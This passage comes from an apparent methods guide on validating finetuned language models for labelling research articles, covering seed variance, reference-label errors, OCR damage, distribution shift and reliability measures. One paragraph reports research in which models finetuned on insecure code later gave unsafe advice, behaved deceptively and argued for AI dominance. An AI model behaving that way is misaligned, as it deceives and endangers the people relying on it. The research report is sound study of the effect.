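seeds for each recipe. This gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Their σ was 4.4 points, so a difference of 6.3 points needs about 11 seeds per recipe and one of 3.2 points about 40. With three seeds, σ itself is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points. If the data-sharing model's recall varies by only one point between seeds, six seeds are enough to detect a two-point loss.

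A poor training setting can cause much of the variation between seeds. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, used LoRA to train a 400-million-weight encoder to recognise unsafe prompts, with 15 seeds. Cutting the learning rate (which controls the size of each training step) by three quarters reduced the standard deviation between seeds from 1.99 to 0.65 points and raised average accuracy by 1.9 points. However, a small spread on familiar data does not guarantee good performance on other data. All eight kinds of model they trained outperformed the one-word verdicts of an untuned Ministral 3 8B on familiar data but did worse than it on adversarial prompts.

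Copies with nearly equal accuracy can still give different labels. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, measure this with consistency, the share of items on which two copies give the same answer. They finetuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy averaged 85.1% with a standard deviation of 0.24 points, but pairs of copies disagreed on 5.2% of questions. Khan and Misri's four clean copies of Laya differed in accuracy by at most 0.1 points but disagreed on 9.5% of items. If the data-sharing model behaved similarly, a different seed would change about 2,000 to 4,000 of the 40,000 labels.

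*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that two independently trained models disagree about as often as each is wrong. In these two cases, the finetuned copies disagreed less often than that, perhaps because they share a starting model and so make many of the same mistakes. On BoolQ, both copies were wrong on 12.3% of questions, compared with the 2.2% expected if their errors were independent.

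Agreement between copies is therefore weak evidence that a label is right. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports the same for two Qwen-2.5-7B models that judge answers. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, and adding the second model raised the effective number of independent judges by only 0.11.

The team shouldn't simply keep the seed with the best score either. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) compared 1,000 finetuned copies of BERT-base and found that the top 15% on validation data were only 0.09 percentage points better than average on test data. Larger BERT models had larger real differences in quality between copies, so it is still worth discarding a copy that has clearly failed. For the rest, the team can choose a seed in advance or take a majority vote. In either case, it should compute the gap between journals with and without a data policy separately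 for each copy and report the range.

The team needs the archived weights as well as the seed, because recording the seed does not make a run repeatable. *AQLoRA* (2026) reports that the scores of three phi-1.5 runs with the same seed had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, compared with 0.25 for six runs with different seeds. The same-seed runs differed because the training software did not use deterministic arithmetic.

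### Wrong answers can change behaviour outside the task

Finetuning on faulty answers can also change a model's answers to unrelated questions. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) describes experiments by Betley and colleagues and by OpenAI in which models from the GPT-4 family were finetuned to write insecure code without warning the user. Afterwards the models gave unsafe advice, behaved deceptively and argued for AI dominance in conversations unrelated to code.

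A few miscoded articles wouldn't necessarily have this effect. Insecure code presented as good code differs from an occasional wrong yes-or-no label, and the experiments by Ouyang and colleagues don't establish how much faulty data it takes. They describe the effect of 10–25% incorrect data as insignificant in one part of their paper and dramatic in another.

A test of how wrong labels affect a model also needs a copy trained on correct answers, because ordinary finetuning changes behaviour too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that models became substantially more harmful in every case tested. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with 1 billion weights, finetuned on the general instruction set Dolly, had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. If a test compares only one clean copy with one noisy copy, a difference like this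 could be mistaken for an effect of the wrong labels.

None of this affects the data if the model only outputs yes or no. It matters if the team publishes the weights or uses the same model to write summaries or answer questions. The team should then ask the starting model and several clean and noisy copies the same unrelated questions.

### When the reference labels are wrong

The labels used for scoring contain mistakes too. For yes-or-no labels, let a be the model's true accuracy, e the error rate of the reference labels, and c the share of items on which both are wrong. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same answer, so they count as agreement, and the measured accuracy is

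a − e + 2c

Suppose the model is right on 92% of articles and the reference labels are wrong on 5%. If the errors are independent, c is 0.08 × 0.05, or 0.4%, and the measured accuracy is 87.8%. If the model has learned to repeat all of the coders' mistakes, c is 5% and the measured accuracy is 97%. Measured accuracy is higher than true accuracy whenever the model repeats more than half of the coders' mistakes.

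Errors shared by the training and test labels can also bias comparisons between models. A finetuned model that has learned the coders' misreading of "available on request" is marked correct for repeating it, while a general model that follows the written rule is marked wrong. The finetuned model may then score higher even though it is less accurate.

Measured recall is particularly vulnerable to labeling errors when true cases are rare. Suppose a review has 50 relevant citations among 1,000, and coders wrongly mark 2% of the other 950 as relevant, so the reference labels contain 69 positives. A model that finds 45 of the 50 relevant citations and correctly rejects the 19 mislabeled ones has a true recall of 90% (45/50) but a measured recall of 65% (45/69).

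Khan and Misri had a second language model label their 1,065 test items, and it disagreed with the reference labels on 37. Laya was wrong on 39.9% of those 37 items, compared with 12.2% of the rest. But counting either label as correct raised Laya's accuracy only from 86.9% to 88.0%, so doubtful labels explained few of its errors. This check would miss any mistakes that the second model shared with the first.

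Teams often check only the items on which the model and the reference labels disagree. This can find wrong labels that lowered the model's score, but it can't find mistakes that the model and the labels share, so corrected scores can only go up. The data-sharing team should also recheck a random sample of the articles on which the model and the labels agree. Once it knows the coders' error rate in both the agreements and the disagreements, it can account for those errors when it corrects the final estimate.

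### Remedies and what they gained

If several coders of uneven quality labelled the training data, the training program can learn whom to trust. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, treat each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess among the K options:

P(label) = β × P_model(label) + (1 − β) / K

Each coder has one value of β, which is near 1 if the coder is reliable and near 0 if the coder is guessing. The program learns these values during training, using only the record of who assigned each label. Suppose there are two options and the model gives a probability of 0.01 to the label that a coder chose. In ordinary training the loss is 4.6, which changes the weights strongly in favour of that label. With REALM the loss is 2.8 if the coder's β is 0.9, but it falls to 0.9 if β is 0.2, so an unreliable coder has little influence.

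On three datasets labelled by crowd workers of very uneven quality, REALM beat the best alternative by 2.9 points on average. The largest gain was on Wikipedia comments labelled as personal attacks or not, where a Flan-T5 model with 250 million weights improved from 84.7% to 92.4% with one label per comment. Taking a majority vote before training was sometimes worse than training on every label. On comments labelled by toxicity, majority voting scored 66.6% and training on every label scored 70.8%, because unreliable workers could outvote reliable ones.

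Most research teams should expect a smaller benefit from REALM, because Ghiasvand and colleagues built their groups from the best and worst workers, which exaggerates the differences between coders. On a fourth dataset, whose raters were evenly trained, REALM made no real difference. The study also tested no model above 780 million weights. The method can misjudge coders when there are only two options, and in one simulated test it estimated a good coder's reliability as 0.28 when the true value was 0.9. It also can't correct a mistake that all the coders make, because their labels then agree.

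Relabelling can correct shared mistakes if the new labels come from people who know the rules. To find doubtful labels, a team can split the training data into five parts, train on four, and list the articles in the fifth whose labels the model considers improbable. The team repeats this for each part to cover the whole set, and coders then read the listed articles. Other methods adjust labels automatically, without this reading. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Ye, Shah and colleagues (2025) adjust doubtful labels written by a language model according to the labels of similar texts. Khan and Misri report that this improved a BERT classifier by about 7 points on average.

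Both approaches work best on scattered mistakes. If nearly every "on request" article has the wrong label, the model will assign those labels a high probability, and so will any method that looks at similar texts. The data-sharing team should instead search its 3,000 training articles for phrases such as "on request" and have people relabel every match. About 9% of its coded articles share data only on request, so people would need to read roughly 270 articles, plus any false matches.

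## Testing on poorer, newer and unfamiliar documents

A model trained on good labels can still fail on documents that differ from its training data. Suppose the data-sharing team took its 3,000 training articles from recent issues of a few large journals, all with clean text. The full collection also contains scans of printed journals, articles from research fields missing from the training data, and articles published later. The 1,000 coded articles are a random sample, so they include some of each kind, but too few to measure how well the model handles them.

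### How documents go wrong before the model reads them

Articles usually come as PDF files, which a program has to turn into text. The program can copy the text from a PDF made on a computer, but a plain scan contains only pictures of the pages, so the program has to recognise the letters using optical character recognition (OCR).

| Fault | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Character errors | "available" becomes "avai1able" | The model misses a familiar phrase |
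| Scrambled columns | The program reads straight across two columns | Lines from another paragraph break up the data statement |
| Scrambled tables | Numbers move out of their columns | An extraction model copies the wrong group's figure |
| Missing pages | The last page is absent | The data statement is gone, so the answer becomes no |
| Abstract in place of full text | The library has no subscription | Abstracts rarely mention data sharing, so the answer becomes no |

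Missing text mostly changes a model's answers from yes to no, which lowers recall and may raise specificity. A team's own settings can also cut text. Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, kept only the first 256 tokens of each text when they finetuned classifiers. They saw no measurable loss in performance, because the politics of most texts are clear early on. The same limit would remove the data statement from many scientific articles, since it often comes near the end.

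The choice of conversion program matters a great deal. Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources*, ran 13 open-source pipelines on Spanish works about the Visigothic kingdom. They sorted 15 documents into five types and transcribed about 15 pages of each by hand. Their main measure was the character error rate:

CER = (S + D + I) / N

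S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted characters, and N is the number of characters in the correct text. The table gives 100% minus this rate. PyMuPDF copies the text stored in the file, Tesseract is a widely used OCR program, and Marker uses models built for documents to find the layout and read the text. In the last column, the general language model Qwen3-8B corrects Marker's output.

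| Document type | PyMuPDF | Tesseract | Marker | Marker + Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor scans with annotations | 91.4 | 91.5 | 97.8 | 90.6 |
| Several columns | 57.3 | 84.7 | 98.1 | 90.3 |
| Clean scans | 90.0 | 95.4 | 99.6 | 51.7 |
| Digital PDFs | 97.5 | 96.5 | 98.3 | 89.5 |
| Scans with no stored text | 0.0 | 77.2 | 99.7 | 92.1 |

PyMuPDF did badly on documents with columns because it read the columns in the wrong order. It returned nothing for scans with no stored text and gave no warning, so a team should count the words in every file before running its model. The table covers only three documents of each type, so small differences mean little, but the gap between Marker and the older programs on columns is very large. Gómez Rey and colleagues used the language models without finetuning them and did not test commercial OCR services.

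Even Marker's average of 98.7% leaves about 39 wrong characters on a page of 3,000, and some characters matter more than others. Several pipelines turned the name of King Liuva II into "Liuva 11" and read the dagger that marks a date of death as the letter t. The first mistake would turn a phase II trial in a clinical paper into a phase 11 trial.

### Artificial damage and real damaged copies

To test the model itself, the team can use a program to change 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the characters in clean, coded articles, then plot recall and specificity against the error rate. People should check a sample of the most damaged articles to confirm that the labels still apply. The curve shows roughly how much damage the model tolerates. In work by Hamdi and others, for example, F1 for finding names fell from 90% to 50% as the character error rate rose from 2% to 30%.

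This test's weakness is that random errors don't resemble real ones. If a program changes each character with 5% probability, it damages 23% of five-letter words (1 − 0.95⁵) and 46% of twelve-letter words. Real scanning errors cluster on worn pages and repeat the same confusions between characters. Scanning can also scramble a column, which changing single characters never does.

The alternative is to compare clean and damaged copies of the same document. Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs in Question Answering on Multilingual Noisy OCR Data*, used historical texts available both as raw OCR output and in corrected form. They finetuned Llama-3.1-70B to write 50,079 questions and answers from the corrected texts. They then prompted six general models, without finetuning them, to answer the questions from each version. The scores below measure how much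 of the correct answer appears in the model's response, first with the corrected text and then with the raw text.

| | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average character error rate | 12.5% | 5.2% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.0 → 46.0 | 54.8 → 43.0 | 15.9 → 5.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63.9 → 50.4 | 54.0 → 43.2 | 17.7 → 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63.7 → 50.2 | 57.6 → 46.1 | 16.4 → 6.5 |

The largest models lost almost as much as the smallest, about a fifth of their score in English and French. The losses in those two languages were similar even though the English text had more than twice as many errors, so the error rate alone is a poor predictor of how much a model's score will fall.

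The scoring exaggerates some of the loss. A model that copies "Bürgermeistet" from the raw text, where the original has "Bürgermeister" (mayor), loses credit although a reader would understand the answer. No model lost more than 1.8% in French on BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning. German answers also average 5.6 words, compared with 2.1 in English, so matching them exactly is hard even with clean text. None of these scores measures how many yes-or-no labels would change in a finetuned classifier.

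Paired copies exist only for documents that somebody corrected or reissued, which may differ from the rest. Real damage also mixes many faults, so comparing the copies shows the total loss but not which faults caused it. Piryani and colleagues sorted passages into low, medium and high noise but set the boundaries separately for each language, so a passage with 20% wrong characters counts as low noise in German, while one with 13% counts as high noise in English.

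The data-sharing team should use both methods. It could find 300 articles that exist as publisher's text and as scans, and run the model on both copies. Suppose 100 of them share their data, and the model finds 90 of these from the clean copies and 78 from the scans. With the scans, it misses 14 that it found from the clean copies and finds two that it had missed. Recall falls by 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4.5 to 19.5. Artificial damage can then help show whether character errors explain the drop or whether the team should look at columns and missing pages.

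Asking a language model to repair the text first often makes it worse. When Piryani and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B correct the raw text for 500 questions per language, the score fell from 45.6 to 42.8 in English, from 41.4 to 29.6 in French and from 5.6 to 3.4 in German, although the share of English answers that matched exactly rose from 9.0% to 12.2%. In the Spanish comparison, Gómez Rey and colleagues added Qwen3-8B to five pipelines, and average accuracy fell in all five, partly because the model changed correct Latin words into Spanish. Both models are small by the standards of December 2026. A stronger one may do better, and testing it on the paired articles would show whether it does.

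Some irregular text should stay as it is. Borenstein (2024), in *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science*, argues that dialect, historical spelling and ambiguity often carry the information social scientists want. A program that standardises such text can remove this information as well as errors.

### Holding out journals, fields, languages and years

A random split puts articles from the same journal in both the training and test sets. If the journal uses a standard sentence for data statements, the model can memorise it and score well without learning to recognise statements worded differently. Holding out whole journals prevents this. The team trains on all journals but one, tests on that one, and repeats this for every journal or a reasonable sample of them. It can hold out fields and languages in the same way.

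A classifier can do well on text like its training data and much worse on text from other sources. Volf and Simko tested nine existing classifiers of political leaning on 12 datasets. A RoBERTa model finetuned on political statements written by GPT-4 had an F1 of 99 on that dataset and 81 on another set of GPT-4 statements. On the ten datasets of text from other sources, it scored between 43 and 58, about as well as guessing between left and right. The 99 is probably too high, because the test items came from the whole dataset and may have included training examples.

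Groups with different names can contain the same documents. Volf and Simko found that two news datasets shared 5,132 texts, which made up 80% of the smaller one. They also used the held-out dataset to choose which saved version of each new model to keep. The data-sharing team should make that choice using a different journal from the one it uses for testing.

A sharp fall in accuracy on a new group of documents can also mean that the group's reference labels are wrong. One classifier that separates political from non-political texts did well on every dataset except a news collection labelled as entirely political, where its accuracy was 33%. Volf and Simko read the texts in that collection that the model had classified as non-political and found that most of them were non-political.

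For changes over time, Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, train a separate model on all the data up to each period and test it on every period. If Mᵢⱼ is the score of the model trained through period i on documents from period j, then

decay = average of Mᵢᵢ − average of Mᵢⱼ over all later periods j

Holzinger and Colletti applied this to papers from 2000 to 2025 in seven subject categories on arXiv, a preprint server. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a paper that belongs in a category above one that doesn't. Most models started between 97% and 98% and lost about three points on later papers, but one built on DeBERTa-v3 lost 6.5 points. On Amazon reviews, DeBERTa-v3 was the most stable model, so a model that is stable on one task may not be stable on another. They froze the text encoders and trained only the layers on top, so they did not test fully finetuned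 models.

Later documents may be harder, which would look like decay. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) handles this by comparing each model with one pretrained on text from the test year. The extra loss grew steadily with the gap between the pretraining year and the test year. The data-sharing team can make a similar comparison by labelling some recent articles, adding them to the training data for a second model, and testing both models on other recent articles. If both do equally badly, newer training data won't help.

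The team should report recall as well as accuracy for each period. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a study by Stepanova and Ross in which models did worse on later documents than on a random split, mostly because of errors on the smaller classes.

### Finetuned and prompted models on unfamiliar text

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, tested more than 350 models to see whether finetuning ties a model to its training documents. They trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and tested on 15 other datasets, including news and medical articles. Prompted models' scores fell less than finetuned models' when the dataset changed. But the best finetuned model scored more than ten points higher than the best prompted model on SQuAD, and about the same on the other datasets.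 Researchers need a high score on the new documents, so a smaller fall doesn't by itself make a model the better choice.

*Bridging Topic, Domain, and Language Shifts* (Waldis and Gurevych, 2023) reports more mixed results on eleven classification tasks. Finetuned DeBERTa-v3 had an average F1 of 82.2 on familiar data and 72.3 when the topic, source or language was new. A change of language lowered its F1 only slightly, from 72.2 to 69.8 for political comments and from 92.1 to 91.3 for product reviews. ChatGPT, with four examples in the prompt, did worse than the finetuned models on new topics but as well or better on new sources. Waldis and Gurevych warn that ChatGPT's original training data may have included some of the test data.

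LoRA made little difference in either study. In the experiments by Awadalla and colleagues, it was neither more nor less robust than full finetuning.

Changing the dataset does not always reduce accuracy much. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, finetuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion weights. For 14 common pairs of training and test datasets, at least one model with over 90% accuracy on familiar data lost no more than three points on the other dataset. Most pairs for checking claims and recognising paraphrases still caused larger losses. Gupta and colleagues recommend stating which kind of shift a test represents, because a good result on one kind is weak evidence about another.

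Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled the question. In *Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts* (2026), researchers finetuned several models on parliamentary minutes and statements from a voting guide. Of these, a German DeBERTa-large was best on texts like the training data, but Gemma-2-2B did better on newspapers and tweets. A team that had compared the two only on held-out minutes would have chosen the weaker model for a study of tweets. In Huynh and Pham's keyword test, a finetuned Qwen2.5-3B lost far more performance than the prompted GPT-5.6-luna.

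*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) tested how well finetuned open models predicted people's answers in studies that were entirely absent from training. The finetuned models reproduced the distribution of answers better than open models prompted to reason first. Matching the distribution better doesn't guarantee better predictions for individuals. For example, if answers have a standard deviation of 1, always predicting the average gives a mean squared error of 1, while drawing predictions at random from the correct distribution gives 2.

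The strongest general models of December 2026 may well compare differently with finetuned models than earlier ones did, so the data-sharing team should test a current one alongside its finetuned model on the held-out journals and use whichever scores better.

### Reporting results for each group of documents

Suppose 85% of the collection is digital text and 15% is scans, and the model's recall is 92% on digital text and 70% on scans. If data sharing is equally common in both, overall recall is 88.7%, which looks acceptable but isn't accurate for either kind of document. It would also be too high for a colleague whose collection is half scans. If scans are more common among journals without a data policy, the errors will distort the team's main comparison.

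The team should choose the groups before it sees the results, for instance by file type, field, language and period. With 20 groups, chance will put about one of them outside its 95% range. Small groups also need extra coding. About 150 of the 1,000 coded articles are scans, and about 45 of those scans are true cases, so a recall of 70% has an interval of 13 points either way. Coding another 270 scans would narrow that to about eight points.

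After adding those scans, the coded articles no longer represent the collection, so the team has to weight the groups:

R = Σ w_g × R_g

Here R_g is recall in group g, and w_g is that group's estimated share of all true cases in the collection.

### Spotting unfamiliar documents without labels

The team can find most broken files with simple checks, such as listing articles that have very few words, many words that aren't in a dictionary, an unexpected language or no reference list. It is much harder to tell whether a readable article differs from the training data in a way that will cause errors.

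One method converts every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts near each other. A program then divides the texts into two clusters without information about which are training texts and which are new. If one cluster contains the training texts and the other contains the new ones, the new texts are clearly different. Waldis and Gurevych calculated this separability for their tasks, on a scale where 100 means the clusters separate the two sets perfectly. The table shows separability alongside the fall in F1 for finetuned DeBERTa-v3 on the seven English tasks.

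| Task | Separability | Fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stance, new source | 86.7 | 33.7 |
| Argument quality, new topic | 78.6 | 10.6 |
| Argument similarity, new topic | 75.8 | 3.0 |
| Relevance of evidence, new topic | 56.3 | 3.3 |
| Review sentiment, new products | 52.7 | 0.5 |
| Whether one text implies another, new source | 40.4 | 39.8 |
| Argument for or against, new topic | 28.7 | 11.2 |

The correlation between the two columns is almost zero. Seven tasks are too few to rule out a relationship, but texts that looked very different sometimes led to only small falls, and the largest fall came on a task with fairly low separability. The two tasks with the largest falls also had the greatest differences in label proportions, which a team can't measure without labels.

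The model's own certainty is also an unreliable sign of falling performance. In classifying arguments as for or against, Waldis and Gurevych found that F1 fell from 75.2 to 64.0 on new topics, while DeBERTa-v3's average certainty fell only from 97.6% to 95.9%.

Sudden events may be easier to detect than slow changes in how authors describe their data. *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* (2025) proposes four measures of drift that require no retraining and tests them on 12,279 labelled social media posts. Model accuracy dropped by as much as 23.4% on posts about COVID-19.

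Such signals are best used to decide which articles people should read. The team can first test a signal on held-out journals it has already coded, to see whether the flagged articles contain more errors than the others. It should then code random samples of both flagged and unflagged articles from the full collection, because coding only the flagged ones would not reveal the errors the signal misses.

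### Testing whether the model says "not reported"

A model that extracts data must be able to output "not reported" when a document doesn't contain the answer. Finetuning can remove this ability. For example, if every training article states the number of participants, the model is trained only to output a number. Both the training data and the test data therefore need examples of missing information.

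The most realistic test items are articles that people have read in full and found to lack the information. These may be rare or unusual, so the team can also delete the value from articles that report one. A number often appears in the abstract, the text and a table, so someone has to check that no copy remains. When tested on both versions of an article, a good model should give the value for the original and answer "not reported" for the edited version.

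The team needs to measure both how often the model makes up a value when an article doesn't report one and how often it returns "not reported" when the article does. A model that always returns "not reported" never makes up a value, so the first rate is meaningless without the second. Even if the model makes up no values in 100 test articles that lack the information, the 95% interval for the true rate extends to about 3.6%.

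When most documents lack the information a model is asked to extract, even a low rate of invention can make a substantial share of the dataset false. Suppose only 1,000 of 5,000 trial reports give a particular measurement. The model correctly extracts 900 of those values and invents one for 5% of the other 4,000 reports. The dataset then has 1,100 values, of which 200 (18%) are false.

Telling a model to abstain may not make it do so. Gómez Rey and colleagues cut pages into blocks and told two vision models, which read images as well as text, to return "NO TEXT" for any block without writing. The models sometimes transcribed stains and other marks as characters. On poor scans, MiniCPM-V produced so much false text that it made more than two and a half times as many errors as there were characters on the pages. These were off-the-shelf models with 4 and 8 billion weights, so the result doesn't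 show what finetuning on blank blocks would achieve.

"Not reported" has to mean that the study did not report the information, and a model can't determine that from an abstract alone. The team should record separately whether each file is a complete article, an abstract or a damaged scan, and treat "not reported" as an answer only for complete, readable articles. The yes-or-no data-sharing model has the same problem, because it answers "no" both when an article shares no data and when the page with the data statement is missing. For incomplete files, the team should record the answer as unknown and try to obtain the full text.

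## Which reliability measures carry information

By this stage the data-sharing team has many sets of labels for the same articles: from two coders, from the model under ten instructions, from repeated runs, and from copies trained with different seeds. The team can compare any two sets with the same formula, but what the score means depends on which sets it compares. A high score between the model and a careful coder is evidence that the model is right, while a high score between two runs shows only that the model is consistent, and it may be repeating the same mistakes.

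### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items that get the same label from two coders or two runs of a model. It is the right figure for some purposes, such as estimating how many labels would change if the team ran the model again, but it misleads when one answer is rare. Suppose two coders look for an uncommon feature in 1,000 articles. Both mark the same 20 as positive, each marks another 30 that the other does not, and neither marks the remaining 920. They agree on 94% of the articles, but of the 50 that each coder marked as positive, the other marked only 20, or 40%.

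Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both coders kept their overall rates but assigned the labels at random. Each coder answers yes for 5% of articles and no for 95%, so p_e is 0.05² + 0.95², or 0.905. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), about 0.37. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.49, which is wide for 1,000 articles because only 80 got a yes from either coder.

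Kappa depends on how common the feature is, even when the coders' skill stays the same. For example, two coders might each find 90% of true cases and correctly reject 95% of non-cases, with independent errors. If half the articles are true cases, the coders agree on 86% of articles and kappa is 0.72, but if 5% are true cases, they agree on 90% and kappa is 0.41. A lower kappa among journals without a data policy might therefore mean only that fewer of their articles share data.

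Kappa also doesn't show the direction of the disagreements. Suppose that, in the first example, one coder marks 60 extra articles and the other marks none. Agreement is still 94% and kappa is 0.38, almost the same as before. But one coder finds the feature in 8% of articles and the other in 2%, which would make any estimate of how common it is unreliable. The team should publish the four counts behind every kappa so that readers can see both problems.

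### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between labels given to the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole set. For categories, disagreement is 1 if two labels differ and 0 if they match. In the example with 1,000 articles, D_o is 0.06 and D_e is 0.095, so alpha is 0.37, the same as kappa. Alpha is more flexible than kappa because it accepts any number of coders, missing labels and ordered scales.

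Researchers usually measure disagreement on numerical scales as the squared difference between two scores, which can make unstable scores look stable. Suppose two runs of a model rate party manifestos from 1 to 10 and differ by exactly one point on every manifesto. If the scores are spread evenly over the scale, two random scores have an average squared difference of 16.5, so alpha is 1 − 1/16.5, or 0.94, even though the runs never gave a manifesto the same score. That is good enough for comparing the average positions of parties, but not for counting the parties above a cut-off.

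### The prompt stability score

Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, apply alpha to a single model by treating each run, or each wording, as if it were a coder:

PSS within an instruction = α across R runs of the same instruction

PSS between instructions = α across V wordings of the instruction, run once each

The researchers tested this on 12 tasks with up to 500 texts each, including tweets, news articles and answers to open survey questions, mostly with GPT-3.5. For the first score, they ran each instruction 30 times. For the second, a paraphrasing program wrote ten rewordings at each of 25 settings, from close paraphrases to text that had drifted from the original meaning. They use 0.8, a figure borrowed from research on human coders, as a rough guide, not a pass mark.

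Most tasks were stable across runs, but several fell below 0.8 when the wording changed, even with close paraphrases. These included judging a tweet's stance and naming the issue a survey respondent considers most important.

A low score can come from badly formatted outputs or from unstable decisions. On the survey answers, both scores rose sharply once Barrie and colleagues removed outputs that were not in the requested format, so the model's decisions had been fairly stable. Removing them made little difference when the model predicted a person's vote from a profile without party or ideology, probably because those profiles contain too little information for a stable answer. The check is cheap enough to run early. It costs about $158 for all 12 tasks, and a small fraction of the labels was enough to show the same broad trends for most datasets. The accompanying software calculates confidence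 intervals by resampling single labels, so the data-sharing team should calculate its own by resampling whole articles.

High scores need more careful interpretation. As Barrie and colleagues say, a stable label can be wrong, and a model that ignores its instruction would score close to 1 on both measures. Averaging can also hide one bad wording. Suppose nine of ten wordings give identical labels and the tenth changes 30% of them. Only 9 of the 45 pairs of wordings include the tenth, so alpha is still 0.88 if yes and no are equally common.

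The score within an instruction can also be high for reasons unrelated to the model's judgement. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured how consistently language models grade answers. At first, 99.8% of repeated requests returned byte-identical answers because the online service was resending stored ones. A team that runs its own model at temperature zero gets nearly identical answers by design, so it learns very little from a score near 1.

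### Testing whether a model can replace a coder

Agreement with people is more useful, but it needs a yardstick, because people also disagree with each other. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison into a statistical test. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher sets one person aside and counts, for each item, how many of the others agree with the model and how many agree with that person. The model earns a point if it does at least as well as the person, and the person earns a point for doing at least as well as the model, so both score when they tie. If ρ_model and ρ_person are the shares of items on which each earns a point, the model beats that person when

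ρ_model > ρ_person − ε

by a statistically significant margin. The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

The allowance ε reflects the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 when the people are crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs most. Suppose the model earns a point on 85 of 100 items and a coder on 90, a gap of five percentage points with a standard error of about five. With the same labels, the model would count as beating the coder if the coder were an expert (ε = 0.2) but not if the coder were a crowd worker (ε = 0.1), which is the reverse of what many researchers would want. A team should choose ε based on how much error its own finding can tolerate.

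On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, passed with at least one prompting method. Results also differed within datasets, so a pass on one variable does not show that a model will pass on another. On photographs of skin lesions, for example, every model that could read images passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape.

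The test needs people who have labelled a shared set of items, which many projects lack. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, drop that requirement. Their program draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the model's label, and compares alpha before and after. It repeats this on resampled items, and the model passes if

α_mixed − α_human + 0.1 × (1 − α_human) > 0

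in at least 95% of the resamples. The last term allows disagreement to rise by a tenth. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, from small open ones to Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 20 datasets. With their standard prompt, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. About 100 items were often enough.

One dataset consists of images whose correct labels are known, so it can be used to check the test itself. On this dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

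The allowance can let a random guesser pass the test when people barely agree. If a random guess replaces one of three human labels, only one of the three pairs still consists of two human labels, so alpha falls to about a third of its value. An alpha of 0.6 falls by 0.4, far more than the allowance of 0.04. But an alpha of 0.05 falls by only 0.03, which is within the allowance of 0.095, so the random guesser passes. Omar and colleagues saw this in simulations when human alpha was below 0.1, and they recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2.

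A model that passes for annotators as a whole may still fail for some groups of them. Omar and colleagues tested models on chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety, and four passed overall. When they repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma-3-12B passed in all of them.

Trying many models until one passes the replacement test makes the pass weaker evidence. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied this test, by Calderon and colleagues, to the grading of students' answers in economics and medicine. Of 5,787 combinations of model, prompt and grading criterion, or about 56 per criterion, 42% passed, yet 90 of the 103 criteria had at least one that passed. If 56 unsuitable combinations each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, and their errors were independent, at least one would pass 94% of the time. Real errors overlap,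 so the true risk is lower, but the team should still pick its model and instruction on the development set and run the replacement test once, on fresh articles.

Neither version of the test can detect a mistake that the model shares with the human coders. A finetuned model may have learned such a mistake from its training labels, so at least some of the coders in the test should be new to the project and work from the written rules.

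Even expert labels may not measure what a study is about. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 general models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching. The models' ratings correlated more with each other than with those of trained experts, though the experts had watched videos of the lessons, which may explain part of that gap. Models that agreed more with the experts were no better at identifying the classes whose pupils went on to learn more, and many of their ratings tended to be higher for classes that learned less. Combining the models' ratings, even by keeping only unanimous ones, weakened the match with learning. A researcher who measured only agreement between models would have seen a strong result throughout.

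### Calibration, and an audit of small models

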